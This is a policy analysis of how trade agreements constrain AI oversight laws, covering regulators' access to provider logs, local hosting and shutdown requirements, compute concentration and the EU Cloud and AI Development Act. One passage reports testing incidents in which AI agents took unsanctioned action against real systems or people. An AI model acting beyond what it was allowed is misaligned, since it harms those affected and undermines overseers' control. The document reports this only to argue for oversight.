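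AI regulators have begun such cooperation. The British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, and that November a group of national institutes and the EU formed an international network, which has run joint tests of models. This work improves testing methods, but members cannot use the network to obtain a company's logs through a foreign counterpart. Some of the institutes have no power to demand logs at home, so they could not share them abroad. The nearest equivalent is probably cooperation among privacy regulators, as in the Canadian investigation of OpenAI, but it covers only personal information.

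### What the access test would require of an AI provider

A trade agreement could apply the same test to AI. Canada would promise not to require the provider of an advanced model to keep records in Canada, as long as Canada's AI regulator had immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the records abroad. Article 2 of the sample law, on logs and incident records, would then apply only to providers that failed the test. However, the test is harder for a chatbot provider to meet than for a bank.

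**Immediate** access is mostly an engineering task. A provider could give the regulator an account for searching the relevant logs, with results returned within minutes. The law would have to specify in advance which requests need a judge's approval, since people tell chatbots more private things than they write on bank forms. Otherwise, every urgent request could cause the kind of dispute that delayed the Tumbler Ridge records for most of a year.

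Direct access to a provider's logs is hard to limit to one country's users. The logs contain conversations from all over the world, and a Canadian official should not be able to read those of users in France. Banks check their customers' identities and know which office holds each account, but a chatbot provider may have only an email address and a network address, which a user can disguise. The provider would have to separate Canadian records from the rest before anyone asked for them, and it would misclassify some.

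Complete access is possible only if the records exist. Banking law specifies which records a bank must keep and for how long, whereas AI providers largely decide for themselves, and some business customers buy services that do not store prompts. A bank's ledger also explains a payment fairly well, while a chat log shows what a model answered but not why, so an investigator might need to put the same question to the same version of the model with the same filters. The provider would then have to preserve retired versions, and the treaty would need to define "information" broadly enough to include supervised tests of them.

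Ongoing access has to continue even if the provider goes bankrupt. Several AI companies have grown quickly on investors' money, and a bankruptcy administrator might delete old logs to save storage costs, or sell them. The remedy in Article 17.18 suggests that the provider could deposit incident records with an independent custodian in a third country, which could release them to regulators under agreed conditions.

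Another country's law may also prevent a willing provider from complying. American law limits when companies that offer communication services may disclose message contents to foreign governments without American legal process. How far this applies to chatbots is unsettled, but a cautious provider might refuse a Canadian regulator's request because of it. The governments would have to remove that obstacle in the agreement, since a provider cannot contract out of its own country's criminal or privacy law.

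Licensing is the most important of three advantages that would make the test easier to enforce in finance. A bank that hides its records can lose the right to operate, and India could use its own law to stop Mastercard from adding customers. Most countries do not license AI models. A government could create a licence for advanced models, or it could work through licensed customers, as DORA does, by requiring hospitals and banks to use only providers that pass the access test. The second route would be quicker, but it would not cover people who use a chatbot on their own phones.

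Finance also has common standards for records. After Lehman failed, regulators struggled to total each institution's exposure, partly because databases identified the same company in different ways. The G20 governments backed a global identifier for companies that trade in financial markets, and regulators began to require it. AI has no equally established way to identify a model version or describe an incident. The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, but it is voluntary.

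The third advantage is long experience of cooperation, which helps a panel as well as the regulators. If Canada claimed that its access to an insurer's records was incomplete, a panel with financial expertise could compare that access with what other supervisors normally receive. A panel would have no such benchmark for AI. Canada might treat any gap in a log as a failure of access and demand local servers, while a provider might claim that a search page with a few months of selected records gave complete access.

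Negotiators could reduce this risk with an annex that lists the records, sets a response time for each kind of request and requires a yearly practice run. A failed run would start the period the provider has to fix the problem. The regulator would then discover a missing log before an incident, and the panel would have the results as evidence. This would make the case for local storage under Article 2 much weaker, but it would weaken the case for Article 1 less, because a regulator who can read every log in California still cannot shut down the model there.

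## Requiring AI models to run on servers in the country

The power to switch a model off is the best argument for Article 1 of the sample law, which requires models to be hosted in the country. But Article 1 is broader than that purpose requires, since it applies however low the risk and however well the provider cooperates. A legislature could require less, and trade agreements treat the milder versions differently.

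### Five versions of a hosting rule

Suppose a legislature has five drafts to choose from:

- Strict hosting: providers may answer local users only from servers in the country. This is Article 1 as it stands.
- Local instance: providers must keep a working copy of the model running in the country, but may also answer local users from abroad and copy conversations there.
- Listed uses: providers must host locally only when hospitals, power companies or similar customers use the model.
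- Subsidy: providers that host locally get a tax credit.
- Permit: providers need a permit to sell their service, and only those that host locally can get one.

| Draft | USMCA | CPTPP | EU–UK and EU–Singapore | RCEP | Indonesia's ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hosting | Breaches both data clauses | Breaches both, so the necessity test decides | On the list of banned restrictions | Breach, but the member judges necessity | Breach while the authorities have access to the data |
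| Local instance | Breaches the anti-localization clause | Breaches the same clause, with a better case on necessity | Unclear, since data can still leave | As above | Probably allowed |
| Listed uses | Breach, unless the government is the customer | Breach, with the best case on necessity | On the list | As above | Breach while the authorities have access |
| Subsidy | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
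| Permit to sell | Same as strict hosting | Same as strict hosting | On the list | As above | Same as strict hosting |

The local instance draft would satisfy the free-flow clause, because a prompt from Vancouver could still go to Oregon. But it would require the provider to rent or buy chips in the country, which anti-localization clauses forbid. A CPTPP member could defend the rule as necessary, and the agreement's wording helps slightly. Like the article on data transfers, the one on computing facilities begins by recognising members' own requirements, including, as the Disruptive Competition Project points out, ones to protect "the security and confidentiality of communications". However, a local instance is much less useful than strict hosting, because inspectors could examine the machine but could not stop the service.

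The draft that covers only listed uses raises the question of who owes the duty. If Canadian law required hospitals to buy only models that run in Canada, it would not directly require anything of the American provider, and a Canadian hospital is not a covered person. The United States would answer that the provider cannot sell to hospitals without Canadian servers, and that the free-flow clause protects its transfers regardless of who owes the duty. The American argument looks stronger. Limiting the law to listed uses helps Canada more under the CPTPP's necessity test, because a hospital that relies on a model to sort emergency patients cannot wait for a foreign court, and the government does not have to justify regulating uses such as homework help.

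Subsidies are the safest way under trade agreements to get servers built. The investment chapters of the CPTPP and the USMCA expressly let a government make a benefit conditional on building facilities or supplying a service in its territory. The USMCA's ban on discriminating between digital products also exempts subsidies, grants and government-backed loans, according to the text from the International Trade Administration. Maciel cites Brazil's REDATA measure, which offered tax incentives and access to renewable energy to attract large cloud companies. A tax credit gives the regulator no new power by itself, since the company may still serve local users from abroad. The government could write inspection and shutdown duties into the subsidy contract, but these would bind only companies that accept the money.

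Whether the anti-localization clause applies to a permit depends on what the company needs the permit for. A permit to sell is a condition of doing business, so the clause should apply if the permit requires local servers. But if an American company wants a large grid connection for a data centre it already plans to build in Alberta, the province could ask in return for inspection rights and some capacity for Canadian users. The clause should not apply there, because the company chose the location itself and could sell its service in Canada without the connection.

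No panel can review any of the five drafts under RCEP. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), expected the digital economy agreement among Southeast Asian countries to take a similar approach to data flows, so that agreement may also keep panels from reviewing such drafts.

Under Indonesia's ART, whether a hosting rule is allowed depends on whether the authorities have access to the data held abroad, assuming that the promise extends beyond finance. The agreement's main body has no general exceptions article (World Trade Institute, *Indonesia*, 2026), so Indonesia would have difficulty justifying a hosting rule as necessary for safety. According to *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, a note by the law firm DFDL, Indonesian officials read the separate data-transfer commitment as covering only commercial data.

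Other ART clauses could indirectly restrict a hosting rule. At least seven of the ten bar the partner from requiring American companies to use or prefer "a particular technology" as a condition of doing business, according to the texts that CCIA quotes. A permit that required a certified national cloud might breach that clause even where a rule on server location did not. Malaysia's ART also incorporates the services commitments Malaysia has made to other countries, except those made within the Southeast Asian bloc. Malaysia belongs to the CPTPP, so the United States could argue that it now benefits from the CPTPP's data clauses without having joined.

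### Hosting rules that already reach AI

Many of the hosting rules that apply to AI companies come from data laws. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, issued in November 2025, allow the government to specify kinds of personal data that the largest data companies may not send out of India. If the government specified the contents of chats, those companies' chatbots would have to answer Indian users from servers in India. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* describes the approaches of Indonesia, Viet Nam and Brunei as more restrictive than those of their neighbours, though it too concerns data, not models.

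American states have also passed such rules. A 2025 Texas law requires health providers to keep electronic patient records in the United States, including records that a cloud company stores for them. The law also regulates how doctors use AI in diagnosis. It sets no rule on where the model must run, but an AI tool that stores a patient's record for a Texas clinic has to store it in the United States. This excludes servers in Canada, so a Canadian storage company could fairly ask its government whether the law is compatible with the USMCA. However, because the duty falls on the clinic, the case would raise the same argument about covered persons as the hospital example.

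The complaints so far come mostly from industry. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) asked the US Trade Representative to treat localization mandates as barriers in its annual report. CCIA argued that these mandates are often protectionist, raise prices, and concentrate sensitive data in one jurisdiction, where it is an attractive target for criminals and foreign spies. It also objected to rules that make satellite operators build in an emergency shutdown capability. An AI law that requires a shutdown capability would probably draw the same objection, even if it lets the provider put its servers anywhere.

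### What a local server gives an overseer

Canadian regulators have already claimed authority over OpenAI without any server in Canada, but a local server gives them something to act on when the company does not comply. Suppose a judge orders a provider to stop a model that is helping a gang attack hospital computers, and the provider asks for a two-week delay. If the model runs in Virginia, Canada has to persuade an American court to step in, and American courts are generally reluctant to enforce other countries' regulatory orders. If it runs in Quebec, officers can take the order to the company that operates the building, whose staff can disconnect the machines within minutes.

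Who operates a data centre may matter more than where it is. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier proposals to have data-centre operators keep records, verify AI companies' promises and act as enforcers. An operator that only rents out machines has less reason to resist an order than the company whose model runs on them.

Physical access also lets investigators preserve evidence before somebody deletes it remotely. They would need to copy what they want before shutting the machine down, because a chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off. If the provider keeps the encryption keys in California, investigators may be unable to read the disks they obtain.

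A service may keep running after its local servers are switched off. Providers design their routing software to send users to another data centre when one fails, so cutting the power in Quebec could move Vancouver's users to Oregon in seconds. Article 1 forbids this, but only the provider can configure the software to prevent it. A provider that obeys this rule would probably also have obeyed an order to stop. Local servers therefore help most when a provider is slow, disorganised or in the middle of an appeal. If a provider openly defied the order, the government would also have to block its foreign service.

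Supporters of local hosting can reply that delay is the usual problem. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. In such an incident the provider may also want to stop the model, but an overseer would rather not depend on how quickly a company abroad notices the problem.

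### What stays abroad

A company can control a server from anywhere. Engineers in California can load new weights, rewrite the model's standing instructions or loosen a filter on a machine in Montreal as easily as on one in Oregon, so a model may change the day after an inspector tests it. Supporters of the requirement would answer that the law can make the local operator hold each update until the provider has filed a description of it. This would work, and the rule would be easier to enforce against a local operator than against a foreign one. But holding updates would also delay security fixes, so the law would need an emergency exemption, and providers would have good reason to call most of their updates urgent.

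Officials who had the server and the model's weights would still have to test the model to learn how it behaves. A server in the country could help with this if the regulator controlled it. The regulator could then test the model without showing the provider its questions, so the provider could not prepare answers to them. But the regulator would need its own testers, and a regulator with testers could also negotiate private testing on a foreign server.

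The people who decide what to train, when to release it and whom to warn usually work at the parent company. In the Tumbler Ridge case, storing the chats on a server in Vancouver would not have changed who decided whether to call the police. Supporters of local hosting point out that a government can seize a data centre, which is an expensive asset, and that this should make the parent more attentive to the government. However, a provider that rents its machines has little to seize, and a government can threaten a provider's access to customers wherever its servers are, as India's central bank did with the card networks.

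The threat works less well for a small country. Maciel notes that companies facing costly data rules in small or unprofitable markets may limit their services or leave. A foreign parent company can also withdraw its model from a local data centre, or its home government can order it to. Requiring local servers does not remove this risk, because it comes from foreign ownership. Governments that mainly fear losing the service would get more protection from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, run on a domestic company's machines.

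### Where the AI chips are

Most countries would find it hard to require AI models to run on domestic servers because they have few suitable chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's summary of estimates from the research group Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the United States' share of AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent, the EU's at less than 5 percent and all other countries' combined at 5 percent. If both estimates are roughly right, the rest of the world has the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s, and richer countries probably hold most of them.

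*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of graphics chips in public clouds that found the same unevenness. The census divided the world into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Article 1 requires only the ability to run models, so countries in the Compute South could perhaps meet it. For a country in the Compute Desert, it would amount to a ban on advanced models until somebody built a data centre.

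New construction will not soon correct this imbalance. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region will host over 90 percent of leading firms' AI capacity. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

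A government that required local hosting would often be sending business to American companies. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, existing and planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, American companies accounted for 56 percent of the value and domestic operators for 19 percent. The figures are rough because the researchers relied on public reports and could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI investment. They used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

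### The price of hosting everywhere

Electricity is not the main cost of a small cluster. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that a cluster of 1,024 H100s needs 1.57 to 2.35 megawatts, including cooling, depending on the building's efficiency. The higher figure is about what 2,000 North American homes use. Water can be a harder constraint in dry countries. At the paper's rate for evaporative cooling in hot climates, the cluster would consume roughly 57,000 to 94,000 litres a day.

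Requiring AI models to run on local servers would raise costs by leaving more chips idle. Suppose users in a small country need 1,000 chips at the busiest hour and 400 on average. A provider with one site there would use 40 percent of its chips on average. Adding a second site that could carry the whole load if the first failed would bring the total to 2,000 chips and cut average use to 20 percent. If only one country had such a law, the waste would be modest because Article 1 would let the provider sell the spare hours to users abroad. If most countries had one, few foreign users would be left to buy those hours, because each country would require its own users to be served domestically. The first government to adopt the rule would therefore see little of this cost, but it would raise the cost for everyone by encouraging others to follow.

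Providers would probably respond by offering small countries an older or smaller model that needs fewer chips. Supporters of local hosting can fairly argue that the shortage may ease, since Stanford HAI finds that global capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. But demand has grown too, and the newest models tend to go first to the largest data centres.

Every new site holds a copy of the model's weights. A thief who copies them once can run the model without its filters, and neither the provider nor any regulator can take it back. The risk of theft comes from keeping the weights in too many places, so CCIA's argument that localization weakens security by gathering data in one place does not apply to them. Guards and engineers good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service are scarce, and fifty sites are harder to staff than five. The host government could also steal the weights.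 Providers can reduce the risk by using chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, but this makes the machine harder to inspect.

The provider's home government may also object. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, and would have limited chip exports. It abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. If the US revived the rule, a provider could face a foreign law requiring it to host its model locally while US law forbade it to export the weights. It could then comply with both laws only by leaving that market.

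### Article 1 as a fallback

These costs are hard to justify for a provider that already cooperates. The redraft below keeps local hosting as a remedy for providers that do not cooperate. It uses the supervisory access test from finance and adds a stopping condition, which the test for banks lacks.

1. A provider may serve an advanced model to users in the country from servers anywhere, so long as the regulator has immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the information it needs to supervise the service, and the provider can stop serving those users within one hour of a lawful order.
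2. The provider must demonstrate both abilities once a year.
3. If the provider fails either condition, the regulator must tell it what went wrong and, to the extent practicable, give it a reasonable time to fix the problem. The regulator may suspend the service in the meantime if there is a danger of serious harm.
4. If the failure continues, the regulator may require the provider to serve those users from the country, or from another country where the provider can meet both conditions.
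5. The requirement ends when the provider passes a new demonstration. The regulator may not choose the provider's hosting company or technology.

This redraft has a good chance of passing the CPTPP's necessity test. It already calls for trying remote access first, the alternative a complaining government would normally propose, and the yearly demonstrations would give the regulator dated evidence of what failed.

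The USMCA is harder to satisfy, because its anti-localization clause has no public policy exception. Paragraph 4 helps by letting a provider choose another country. A provider that could realistically move to Ireland does not have to "use or locate computing facilities" in Canada. If Ireland is not a realistic option, Canada could argue under the general exceptions that the hosting order secures compliance with a safety law, namely the duties in paragraph 1. That argument suits the redraft much better than the original, because the order applies only to a provider that has broken those duties. A treaty amendment would be safer. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) reports that after the joint review began on 1 July, the United States said it would not extend the agreement in its current form. The USMCA remains in force, and Canada could use the talks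 to propose an AI version of the rule for banks.

Under the EU agreements, a hosting order would still be a banned restriction for as long as it was in force. A party to the Singapore agreement could defend the order under the public policy exception, while a party to the UK agreement would need the general exceptions. Indonesia's ART matches the access half of the redraft almost word for word but has no equivalent of the stopping condition, so it is unclear whether Indonesia could order local hosting if a provider handed over every record but could not stop its model within an hour. Under the ARTs that promise only transfers across "trusted borders", a partner could argue that a border is no longer trusted if the provider across it does not cooperate, though the United States would probably disagree.

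Viet Nam has tried a similar design for data. A 2022 decree required foreign companies in ten kinds of online service to store users' data in the country only if someone had used the service to break the cybersecurity law and the company had failed to act on the authorities' written requests. The company then had twelve months to comply. The authorities could abuse this trigger because the law also covers political speech. The redraft's trigger is narrower, and a court can use the record of a drill to check whether the provider met it.

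The local hosting fallback in paragraph 4 would come too late in an emergency, as supporters of permanent local hosting will object, because a provider may need months to install chips. Paragraph 4 serves mainly as a threat, and the regulator would use the suspension in paragraph 3 during an emergency. A suspension also restricts data transfers, but it is easier to defend than a rule about location because the regulator could impose it equally on a provider with servers in the country.

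Suspension does not work for a hospital or power company that cannot operate without the model. A legislature could require a tested local backup from the start for a short list of such uses, relying on the security exception or, where the government is the customer, the procurement exclusion. The backup could be a less capable open-weight model running on a few machines on site, which might be enough to keep a hospital running for a week.

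## Cloud sovereignty rules: control of the provider as well as location

A model can run on domestic servers while the company that operates them answers to a foreign government. European cloud regulators faced this problem before AI regulators did. At first they mostly looked at where a provider kept its data, but they now also look at who owns the provider, who can log in to its machines and which countries' courts can give it orders.

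### The CLOUD Act and data held abroad

In 2013 American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data there. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016. The Supreme Court had heard the government's appeal when Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

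Under the US CLOUD Act, a company that offers communication, storage or computing services to the public must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. If staff in Seattle can retrieve a file from a subsidiary's server in Frankfurt, an American court can order the company to retrieve it. A European company that does enough business in the United States can receive such an order too.

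Under the CLOUD Act, investigators still generally need a judge's warrant to read messages stored abroad, and must show probable cause to believe that the messages contain evidence of a crime. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the UK and Australia have. If the order conflicts with another country's law, the provider depends on the court's willingness to weigh that country's interests.

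These agreements also help the foreign government, because they lift the American ban on companies giving it the contents of messages directly. Canada began negotiating one in 2022, which could help Canadian police obtain chat records from an American company. But the agreements cover only investigations of serious crime, so a privacy commissioner or an AI regulator could not use them.

The EU's privacy regulation and its Data Act limit when cloud companies can obey foreign orders that have no basis in an international agreement. American law could therefore require an American provider in Frankfurt to obey an order that EU law forbids it to obey.

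Such conflicts seem to be rare. Amazon said in 2025 that, since it began publishing the figure in 2020, it had not given the US government any business or government customers' content stored outside the United States in response to a request. But in June 2025, when a French Senate committee asked Microsoft's French legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French approval, he said under oath that he could not. A health ministry choosing a provider for the next ten years has reason to consider both Amazon's record and the lack of a guarantee from Microsoft.

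Governments also fear losing access to cloud services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said that it had not cut off its services to the court. Storing the emails in the Netherlands would not have protected the prosecutor if someone in the United States could close the account.

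### France's SecNumCloud

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has assessed cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud since 2016. In 2022 it added criteria meant to protect customers from non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep its customers' data there. Non-EU companies may hold no more than 24 percent of the provider's capital or voting rights individually, and no more than 39 percent collectively.

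Companies do not need the qualification to sell cloud services in France. It has force because state purchasing rules direct government bodies to put particularly sensitive data on services that meet these criteria or equivalent ones.

Providers that meet the ownership limits can still use American technology. In December 2025 ANSSI qualified S3NS, which is controlled by the French defence group Thales and runs Google's cloud software in France. Google supplies the software and updates, while S3NS operates the machines and holds the customers' data. An American court could order Google to produce that data, but Google should be unable to comply. Because S3NS depends on Google for updates, the arrangement protects the data better than it protects the long-term continuity of the service.

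### The dispute over the EU certificate

France wanted the same protection across the EU. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had begun writing a common certificate for cloud services. In drafts from 2022 and 2023, providers could reach the highest level only if they had their headquarters in the EU and no non-EU company controlled them.

The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among the governments that objected. They thought a cybersecurity certificate should test security and leave ownership, a political question, to elected lawmakers. They also worried about losing access to the best services and about US retaliation. American companies added that other EU laws could make the voluntary certificate compulsory for hospitals or power companies.

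A draft in March 2024 dropped the ownership criteria and asked providers only to disclose where they were based and which laws applied to them. Airbus, Orange and other European companies protested, and the scheme stalled. The European Commission still had not adopted the certificate when it proposed the law described below, more than two years after that draft.

The objectors had a good point about using one certificate for both security and foreign control. A company can have excellent security and still have to obey a foreign warrant, so a buyer would learn little about either from a combined certificate. The new proposal still requires providers to have a cybersecurity certificate but covers foreign control under separate criteria.

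### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June 2026 in response to the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers. Three non-EU companies hold over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Much of the proposal is about building data centres, but one part would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria, which become stricter at each level.

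| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor, every year | An independent auditor, every year | An independent auditor, every year |
| Location | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU | Also staff, subcontractors and technical support | Same as level 2 | Same as level 2 |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens | EU citizens |
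| Ownership | Any | Any, with safeguards | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | No foreign control |
| Foreign law | No duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | Provider must prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption | Same safeguards for providers from approved countries | No provider under foreign control qualifies |
| Software | No rule on origin | Component list, audits of foreign security code, exit plan | Same as level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |

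Public bodies can waive some of the location rules. At the first three levels, for example, data may leave the EU if the buyer explicitly requires it.

Level 1 mostly concerns location. An American company with an Irish subsidiary and European data centres could probably meet it through self-assessment. The rule on software flaws seems aimed at China, where companies must report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours.

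Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its legal, technical and organisational measures prevent foreign states and companies from accessing customer data, interrupting the service, or making the provider apply foreign sanctions that EU law does not recognise. On a strict reading, a provider does not meet this condition if its American parent can order its engineers to copy a file. An auditor might, however, accept customer-held encryption keys and a ban on logging in from abroad as enough. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a note by the law firm William Fry, concludes that the two lower levels remain open to the large American companies. The European Commission writes that the "sovereign" versions American providers have launched do not remove the underlying problem, so certifying them at Level 2 may be awkward for it.

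American companies cannot reach level 4, and could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States. To approve a country, it would have to find that the country:

- has an EU decision recognising its data protection as adequate
- cannot obtain data from the provider in ways that conflict with the EU's Data Act
- cannot make the provider interrupt a service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise
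- has no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology
- keeps its own cloud market open to EU providers and gives them equivalent access to public contracts

The United States fails the second condition because of the CLOUD Act, and export controls make the fourth doubtful. William Fry reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that American companies would find the highest levels very difficult to reach while the Act remains in force. Close allies might struggle too. Canada has a data protection decision for its commercial companies, but it also imposes its own sanctions, which do not always match the EU's.

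### Who would have to buy which level

Each member state would first assess the risks of its public bodies' work. It would identify activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order" in sectors such as energy, health, defence, policing and justice, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity. It would consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state read it or the service stopped. The Commission could replace a choice it considered inadequate. Public bodies would then have up to twelve months to move to a suitable provider. They would use level 1 for all other public activities.

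A public body could depart from these rules if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable offers, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The first exception could matter for AI, because a hospital might argue that no European provider offers a comparable model.

Most public sector activities would fall at level 1, the lowest. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report from a European digital policy organisation, puts the share at about 70 percent. The Commission estimates that 10 percent of uses would need the levels that exclude foreign providers, according to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026). It expects only about 1 percent to need level 4, according to the William Fry note republished by Mondaq. If these estimates are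 consistent, about 20 percent would fall at level 2.

Private companies would not have to buy cloud services with a recognised level. Those in critical sectors could choose to carry out a similar assessment, and the Commission could later make it compulsory for them and specify measures they must take. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that a provider could operate in the EU without a recognised level, though it might need one to win public customers.

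The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Most of it would apply one year after entering into force, which is also the deadline for the first risk assessments. If lawmakers agreed by the end of 2027, some ministries might not have to change providers until late 2029. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), cloud companies will not know which level their customers need until member states finish the risk assessments.

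### How far the proposal reaches AI services

Despite its title, the proposal applies the four levels only to cloud computing services. It mentions AI systems elsewhere, including in rules on joint purchasing and in a scoring rule that favours European technology in public tenders.

Many AI products are probably cloud services. The European Parliamentary Research Service counts applications used over a network as one of the three main kinds of cloud service. If a ministry's staff use a browser chatbot that runs on the provider's machines, the ministry is probably buying a cloud service and would need one at the right level. If the ministry licenses a model and runs it on its own servers, no level applies.

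Even where the levels apply, the criteria don't fit AI well. At level 2, a provider could protect stored files by letting the customer keep the encryption keys. But a model normally has to process prompts unencrypted, so the provider's machines hold readable text while they compute an answer. Chips that decrypt data only inside a protected area reduce this risk, but an auditor would have to test them.

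At level 3, a European company could probably run an American model. The criteria allow foreign software if the provider blocks remote features that could disrupt the service. An American developer that only licensed its weights might resemble Google in the S3NS arrangement. If its engineers also helped run the service, the developer would probably count as a subcontractor, and the service would not meet the criteria, which bar subcontractors under foreign control.

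Level 4's effect on AI services depends on whether a model's weights count as software. The proposal borrows a definition of software as computer code, but weights are numbers that the code uses. If weights count, the provider must show that no foreign company controls the model's development, which rules out almost every leading model. If they do not, a defence ministry could buy a service that meets the strictest European standard but depends on an American company for every improvement to its model. The assessment does not cover hardware, so all four levels allow American chips.

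From level 2 upwards, the rules also bar foreign companies from using data generated by the service to train AI systems. Open Future objects that this rule does not clearly cover everything a customer puts into the service, and does not stop a provider from training its own models on customer data inside the EU. The European Commission partly addresses this in its list of evidence for auditors, which includes contract terms that limit the use of data to delivering the service. But the list is only indicative, so a clear ban in the criteria would be safer.

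None of the levels requires a provider to show an AI regulator how a model behaves or to report a dangerous conversation. The auditor checks who controls the service, and the European Commission leaves model safety to the AI Act.

### The trade-law design

The proposal uses public purchasing partly because trade law restricts governments less in that area. The GATS exempts government purchases of services from its main duties. The CPTPP and the USMCA exclude procurement from their digital chapters, and the United States has no digital trade agreement with the EU to invoke.

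It could still invoke the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the members that joined it, including the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and the UK. Each government lists the agencies and services it opens to foreign suppliers above certain contract values. For purchases on its list, it may not treat a locally established supplier worse because foreigners own it. If a listed agency buys at level 3 or 4, it treats the Irish subsidiary of an American company worse for that reason.

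The EU would therefore need an exception, and it chose the public order threshold to fit one. The procurement agreement allows measures necessary to protect "public morals, order or safety", under much the same conditions as the general exceptions. The preamble cites this provision. Tying the higher levels to a risk assessment also helps to meet the necessity test, because a member state would have a written reason for excluding foreign providers from each activity.

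The defence looks strongest for police files, court records and emergency services. It is weaker in several other places.

Level 1 applies by definition to activities that the risk assessments did not connect with public order, so the exception fits it poorly. The large American companies would have little reason to complain, since they already have European subsidiaries and data centres. A Canadian cloud company with no office in Europe would have a better case.

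Two of the conditions for approving a foreign country concern market access for EU companies. Market access does not make a French court's files any safer, though it may be a fair thing to ask of a trading partner. A complaining government would cite these conditions as evidence that the EU was also bargaining for contracts.

The scoring rule for tenders is even harder to defend. Public buyers would give credit for European technology and for hardware designed or made in the EU, and the preamble suggests at most 15 of 120 points for this. The procurement agreement bans "offsets", meaning conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Fifteen points would rarely decide a contract, but the ban has no exemption for small offsets, and the rule's main purpose is to support European industry.

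The United States could also cite level 2 to argue against level 3. If the level 2 safeguards prevent foreign access, the level 3 ban on foreign ownership seems unnecessary. If they do not, the EU is accepting a risk for some public order activities that it calls unacceptable for others. The EU could reasonably answer that safeguards reduce the risk without removing it, and that a government may want more protection for a military hospital than for a regional water company.

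Procurement law would not protect the EU from a trade challenge if the European Commission used its power over private companies. A rule that private hospitals must buy level 3 services, for example, would be ordinary regulation, open to challenge under the EU's GATS commitments on computer services and its digital agreements with the UK and Singapore. The Commission expects some private companies to adopt the requirements without any rule, because companies in regulated industries tend to copy public buyers. Trade law hardly covers a bank's voluntary preference for a level 3 provider.

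### Too little sovereignty or too much discrimination

In their Open Future report, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion say they think the proposal is likely to preserve the status quo. They argue that it treats dependence on a few foreign companies as an information security risk. A tax office that would need years to leave its American provider might therefore stay at level 1 because nobody had shown that its files were especially sensitive.

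They also warn that the levels could become a ceiling. Under the draft, public bodies outside the public order category "shall use" services recognised at level 1. The Commission calls this a minimum in its explanation of the draft, but the article does not contain the words "at least". Irion told the University of Amsterdam that the proposal could even prevent public bodies from consciously choosing a European alternative. The risk seems real but easy to fix by adding those words. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a town council may demand level 3 for its library, which would be harder to defend as a public order measure.

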